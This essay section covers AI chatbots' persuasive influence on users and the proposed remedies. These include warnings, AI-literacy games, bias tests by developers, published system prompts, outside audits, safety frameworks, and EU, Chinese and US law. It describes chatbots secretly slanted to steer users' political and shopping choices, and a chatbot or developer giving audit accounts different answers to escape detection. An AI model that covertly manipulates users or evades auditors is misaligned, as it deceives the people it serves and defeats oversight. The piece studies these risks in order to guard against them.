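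The results for shopping are less encouraging. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which people chose an e-book with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 27% of people chose one, compared with 61% when it was also instructed to promote them. Adding "Sponsored" labels and an explicit warning lowered the 61% to 55.5%. That drop is about a sixth of the promotion's effect and could have been due to chance.

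| What people were told | Experiment | Reduction in the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| This is AI-generated | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detectable |
| This is AI-generated, and these are its goal and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% |
| AI models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
| AI may be biased despite efforts to make it balanced | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detectable |
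| ChatGPT's training data favours the party you oppose | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| The same, with its chief executive's links to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |
| The chatbot will promote some products, which carry labels | Salvi and colleagues | 17%, possibly chance |

The general notices in the third and fourth rows look similar, but only one worked. Small samples don't explain this, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's results rule out a reduction of more than about 17% from their general notice. The wording is a more likely reason. DiGiuseppe and Robison presented bias as an accident that developers try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand told people that the model might have a motive. The topics also differed, so a direct comparison of the two texts would be useful.

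Warnings about motives don't work everywhere, though. Mor Naaman, a co-author of the study on biased autocomplete, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" against the bias. Warnings may work better in political debates because people there have an opponent to argue with, while shoppers and writers are trying to finish a task. People who received effective warnings in debates did argue more. If warnings work by making people argue, they will do less against a slant in an answer about household budgets, because the user doesn't think of that conversation as a debate.

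### What warnings cost

A warning can make people resist accurate information as well as manipulation. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot defended the consensus among economists and had instructions not to make anything up. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22% of those given the strongest warning. A politician who calls a chatbot biased can therefore make its accurate corrections less persuasive, whether or not the accusation is fair. The two photographs of Altman show how easily someone on either side could accuse the same company of bias.

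Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison found a small fall of 0.1 standard deviations, and also found that people were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

None of these experiments tested warnings that people had already seen many times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect warnings to have less effect as users get used to them. Their more detailed disclosure also depends on the developer describing the chatbot's purpose honestly, which a developer that secretly steers its users would not do.

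### Teaching people how chatbots work

Lessons about AI might have a longer-lasting effect than a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 Americans either watched a video on the history of AI or played a game in which they acted as a language model in training. Players predicted the next word, imitated example answers and chose the reply that a reward model would score higher. All participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no reason, or recommended a hotel.

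People who played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who watched the video. Someone with a 50% chance of being persuaded after the video would have about a 37% chance after the game. But the result only just reached statistical significance, the tasks were not political, and people encountered the chatbot minutes after the lesson.

A warning's emphasis also affects how well it works. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people AI advice on medical decisions. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when they read how often the AI was wrong than when they read how often it was right, although the two figures give the same information.

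### Fewer human-like cues, or more than one voice

Other proposals change the chatbot itself. In *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2023) argued that businesses could make their chatbots less human-like but profit from making them more human-like.

A rule that only limited how human-like chatbots seem would do little to protect against political influence. In the experiments on style, a friendly manner added little or nothing to a chatbot's persuasiveness, and a plain assistant was sometimes more convincing. A developer could remove the chatbot's name, emojis and compliments but keep its political slant. Such a rule is easier to justify as a way to reduce dependence, especially among children and lonely people who use companion chatbots. It might also reduce political influence indirectly if people talked less to a chatbot they liked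 less.

Balanced answers would prevent the one-sided selection of evidence that misled people in the number puzzle. But somebody has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, since giving equal space to the claim that the moon landings were faked would misinform people. Balanced answers can also still change opinions. The neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment made people more favourable to some of the laws it described.

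Ghosh and colleagues propose replacing the chatbot's single voice with several characters who answer side by side. A question about rent control might get replies from a tenant, a landlord and an economist. Users would then have to compare the answers instead of accepting a finished one. The same model could produce all the characters, which keeps the cost down.

The proposal is based on a review of other research. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that most studies of such systems rely on automated scores or expert ratings rather than ordinary users. They also cite evidence that a model can drift out of an assigned character within about eight turns. A more basic problem is that the developer still chooses the characters. The developer could make the display look balanced while giving the landlord good arguments and the tenant bad ones.

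### How developers test for even-handedness

Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025 that works by comparing pairs of requests:

1. The testers write two requests that differ only in their politics, such as one for an essay in favour of stricter immigration rules and one for an essay against them.
2. The chatbot answers each request in a separate conversation.
3. Another language model reads both answers and judges whether the chatbot helped equally well with each. It also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing arguments and whether the chatbot refused.
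4. The testers repeat this for 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and report the share of pairs that pass.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) scored slightly higher for even-handedness than Anthropic's own models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

This standard counts a chatbot as neutral if it treats opposite requests equally. A chatbot could pass by writing two excellent one-sided essays, which would show little about which facts it chooses when a user asks an open question. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy when the evidence favours one side. Anthropic chose the topics, defined the two sides in terms of American politics and used its own model as the main grader, but it also checked the grading with an OpenAI model and released the test for others to run.

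OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scores the answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's political language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. A chatbot that flattered liberals and conservatives equally could do well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness but would lose marks here for amplification.

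OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. One analysis found that about 0.5% of conversations with Claude were political. If the share is the same for ChatGPT, 0.01% of all replies would be about 2% of the political ones.

### Published prompts and repeated outside audits

A developer's own tests can't show whether the developer can be trusted. Publishing the system prompt helps, because outsiders can search it for political instructions and compare versions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that publication could also protect users directly, but only if they saw the relevant instruction before they started chatting, and few people will look for a prompt on a developer's website. A published prompt also doesn't show how the model was trained, and readers have to take the company's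 word that it is the prompt in use. Even the real prompt may not explain a chatbot's behavior. Grok's tendency to look up Elon Musk's views, for example, did not come from any line in its prompt.

Outside audits can find a slant whatever its source. An auditor asks a chatbot the same questions every week, several times each because answers vary at random, and looks for a sudden change. The New York Times did something similar with Grok by rerunning old prompts. A good auditor would use the same product as the public, with web search and memory switched on, and pose as users with different politics to tell a slant from sycophancy.

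Such an audit could find steering that individual users miss. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, the chatbot mentioned the subject in about 11% of the conversations that gave it an opening to do so. An auditor who held 100 such conversations would expect about 11 mentions. If each mention were equally likely to favour either side, all 11 would favour the same side only about once in 1,000 such audits. But an auditor with no reason to suspect steering on basic income would have to test hundreds of subjects. A developer might also recognise the test accounts and give them different answers. Nor can an audit establish intent, since an innocent change in training could produce the same pattern.

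### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

The largest developers also have frameworks that set out which model abilities would call for extra safeguards, and they disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle such risks through its behaviour rules, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

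By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. A model would reach it if somebody could misuse the model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk but made no commitments on it, on the grounds that researchers did not yet understand it well enough.

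These frameworks mainly concern what outsiders might do with a powerful model, or what the model might do by itself. A company that slanted its own chatbot could stay below every threshold, because a modest slant in many answers doesn't require unusual persuasive ability. OpenAI has promised not to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, which addresses that case more directly, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept the promise.

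### What the law requires in December 2026

The most relevant rules cover disclosure, serious harm and companionship. Only a few of them could apply to a developer that secretly slants political answers.

| Rule | Dates | Main requirement | Could it reach a quiet slant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must tell people that they are AI | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since 2 February 2025 | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Perhaps, if the harm is serious enough |
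| EU Digital Services Act | Applies fully since February 2024 | Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections | Yes, where a chatbot is part of such a service |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Published December 2025 | Reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and limits on emotional manipulation | Not a slant that the state favours |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Regular reminders, and a procedure for users at risk of suicide | No |
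| California's companion law | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, a suicide procedure and extra protection for minors | No |
| California's bot law | In force since July 2019 | No hiding that a bot is a bot in order to sway a vote | Not if the chatbot identifies itself |

**Disclosure in the EU.** The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what Article 50 requires. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, though companion chatbots and chatbots that give financial advice will probably need to repeat it. A line in the terms and conditions does not count. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

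An AI agent that deals with other people must also disclose whom it acts for, but an ordinary chatbot does not have to explain what its developer wants users to believe. The duty does not cover autocomplete. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not postpone this duty. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, the amendment extended the deadline only for marking AI-generated content from older systems, to 2 December 2026.

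One stated aim of the notice is to help people judge how far to trust a chatbot's answers. The experiments suggest it won't help much with this in political conversations, where nearly everyone already knows they are talking to an AI. The notice may still prevent fraud and impersonation.

**Manipulation in the EU.** Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban can apply even if nobody intended to deceive, but the Commission's guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which appeals to reason and emotion but explains the system's objectives. A chatbot secretly instructed to favour one party would not fit that description.

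Using a chatbot to sway voters might still be legal, because the ban applies only when all its conditions are met. The technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The Commission's guidelines discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A vote for a different party doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. A regulator could argue that swinging an election harms a whole group of people, but it would have to prove the effect, and the best field test found hardly any effect.

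The AI Act also classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote. "Intended" refers to the use that the company itself specifies, so a developer with a secret political aim would describe its chatbot as a general-purpose assistant. The EU has also postponed the strict duties for high-risk systems, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Digital Services Act is more promising because it treats effects on elections and public debate as risks in their own right and requires yearly independent audits. It covers X, where Grok answers in public. It covers a separate chatbot only if that chatbot counts as a very large search engine or platform.

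China's draft rules cover services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user. They would forbid emotional manipulation and require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also require training data to reflect "core socialist values". The rules would therefore protect users from a company's influence but strengthen the state's.

The New York and California companion chatbot laws mainly address the risk of suicide and children's attachment to chatbots. California defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help. A company could fully comply with both laws and still have its chatbot favour one party in every political answer.

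### The free-speech objection

A government could close these gaps by requiring chatbots to be politically neutral. The main objection is that the government would then have to decide what neutral means. Officials appointed by the party in power would rule on whether an answer about abortion treated each side fairly. Chinese regulators already have such authority over chatbots, and the American order on ideological neutrality shows that an elected government can define bias mainly as its opponents' ideas.

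In the United States, a law requiring chatbots to be politically neutral would probably be unconstitutional. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court reasoned that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech, and that a state may not override them just to create a better balance of views. A chatbot developer can argue that its rules for political answers are the same kind of editorial choice.

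The comparison with newspapers has weaknesses. Newspaper editors choose each article, while nobody at a developer reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. Readers also know that a newspaper has an editorial line. In a 2025 case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech. But users have an interest in hearing political ideas that their government dislikes, so a ruling that chatbots' answers have no protection at all would be dangerous for them too.

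Disclosure rules are easier to defend. American courts have more readily allowed laws that make companies state plain facts about their products, and a law could require developers to publish any instruction that favours a party, candidate or policy. Companies could still run openly conservative or socialist chatbots. Consumer law could also help, because a company that advertises an objective assistant and secretly tells it to favour a candidate may be deceiving its customers. A court could decide that without defining political neutrality. Enforcing either approach would require access to company records or regular outside audits, because otherwise only the developer would know about the instruction. Neither would catch a slant that arose in training without anyone's instruction, which a developer can't disclose until someone has measured it.
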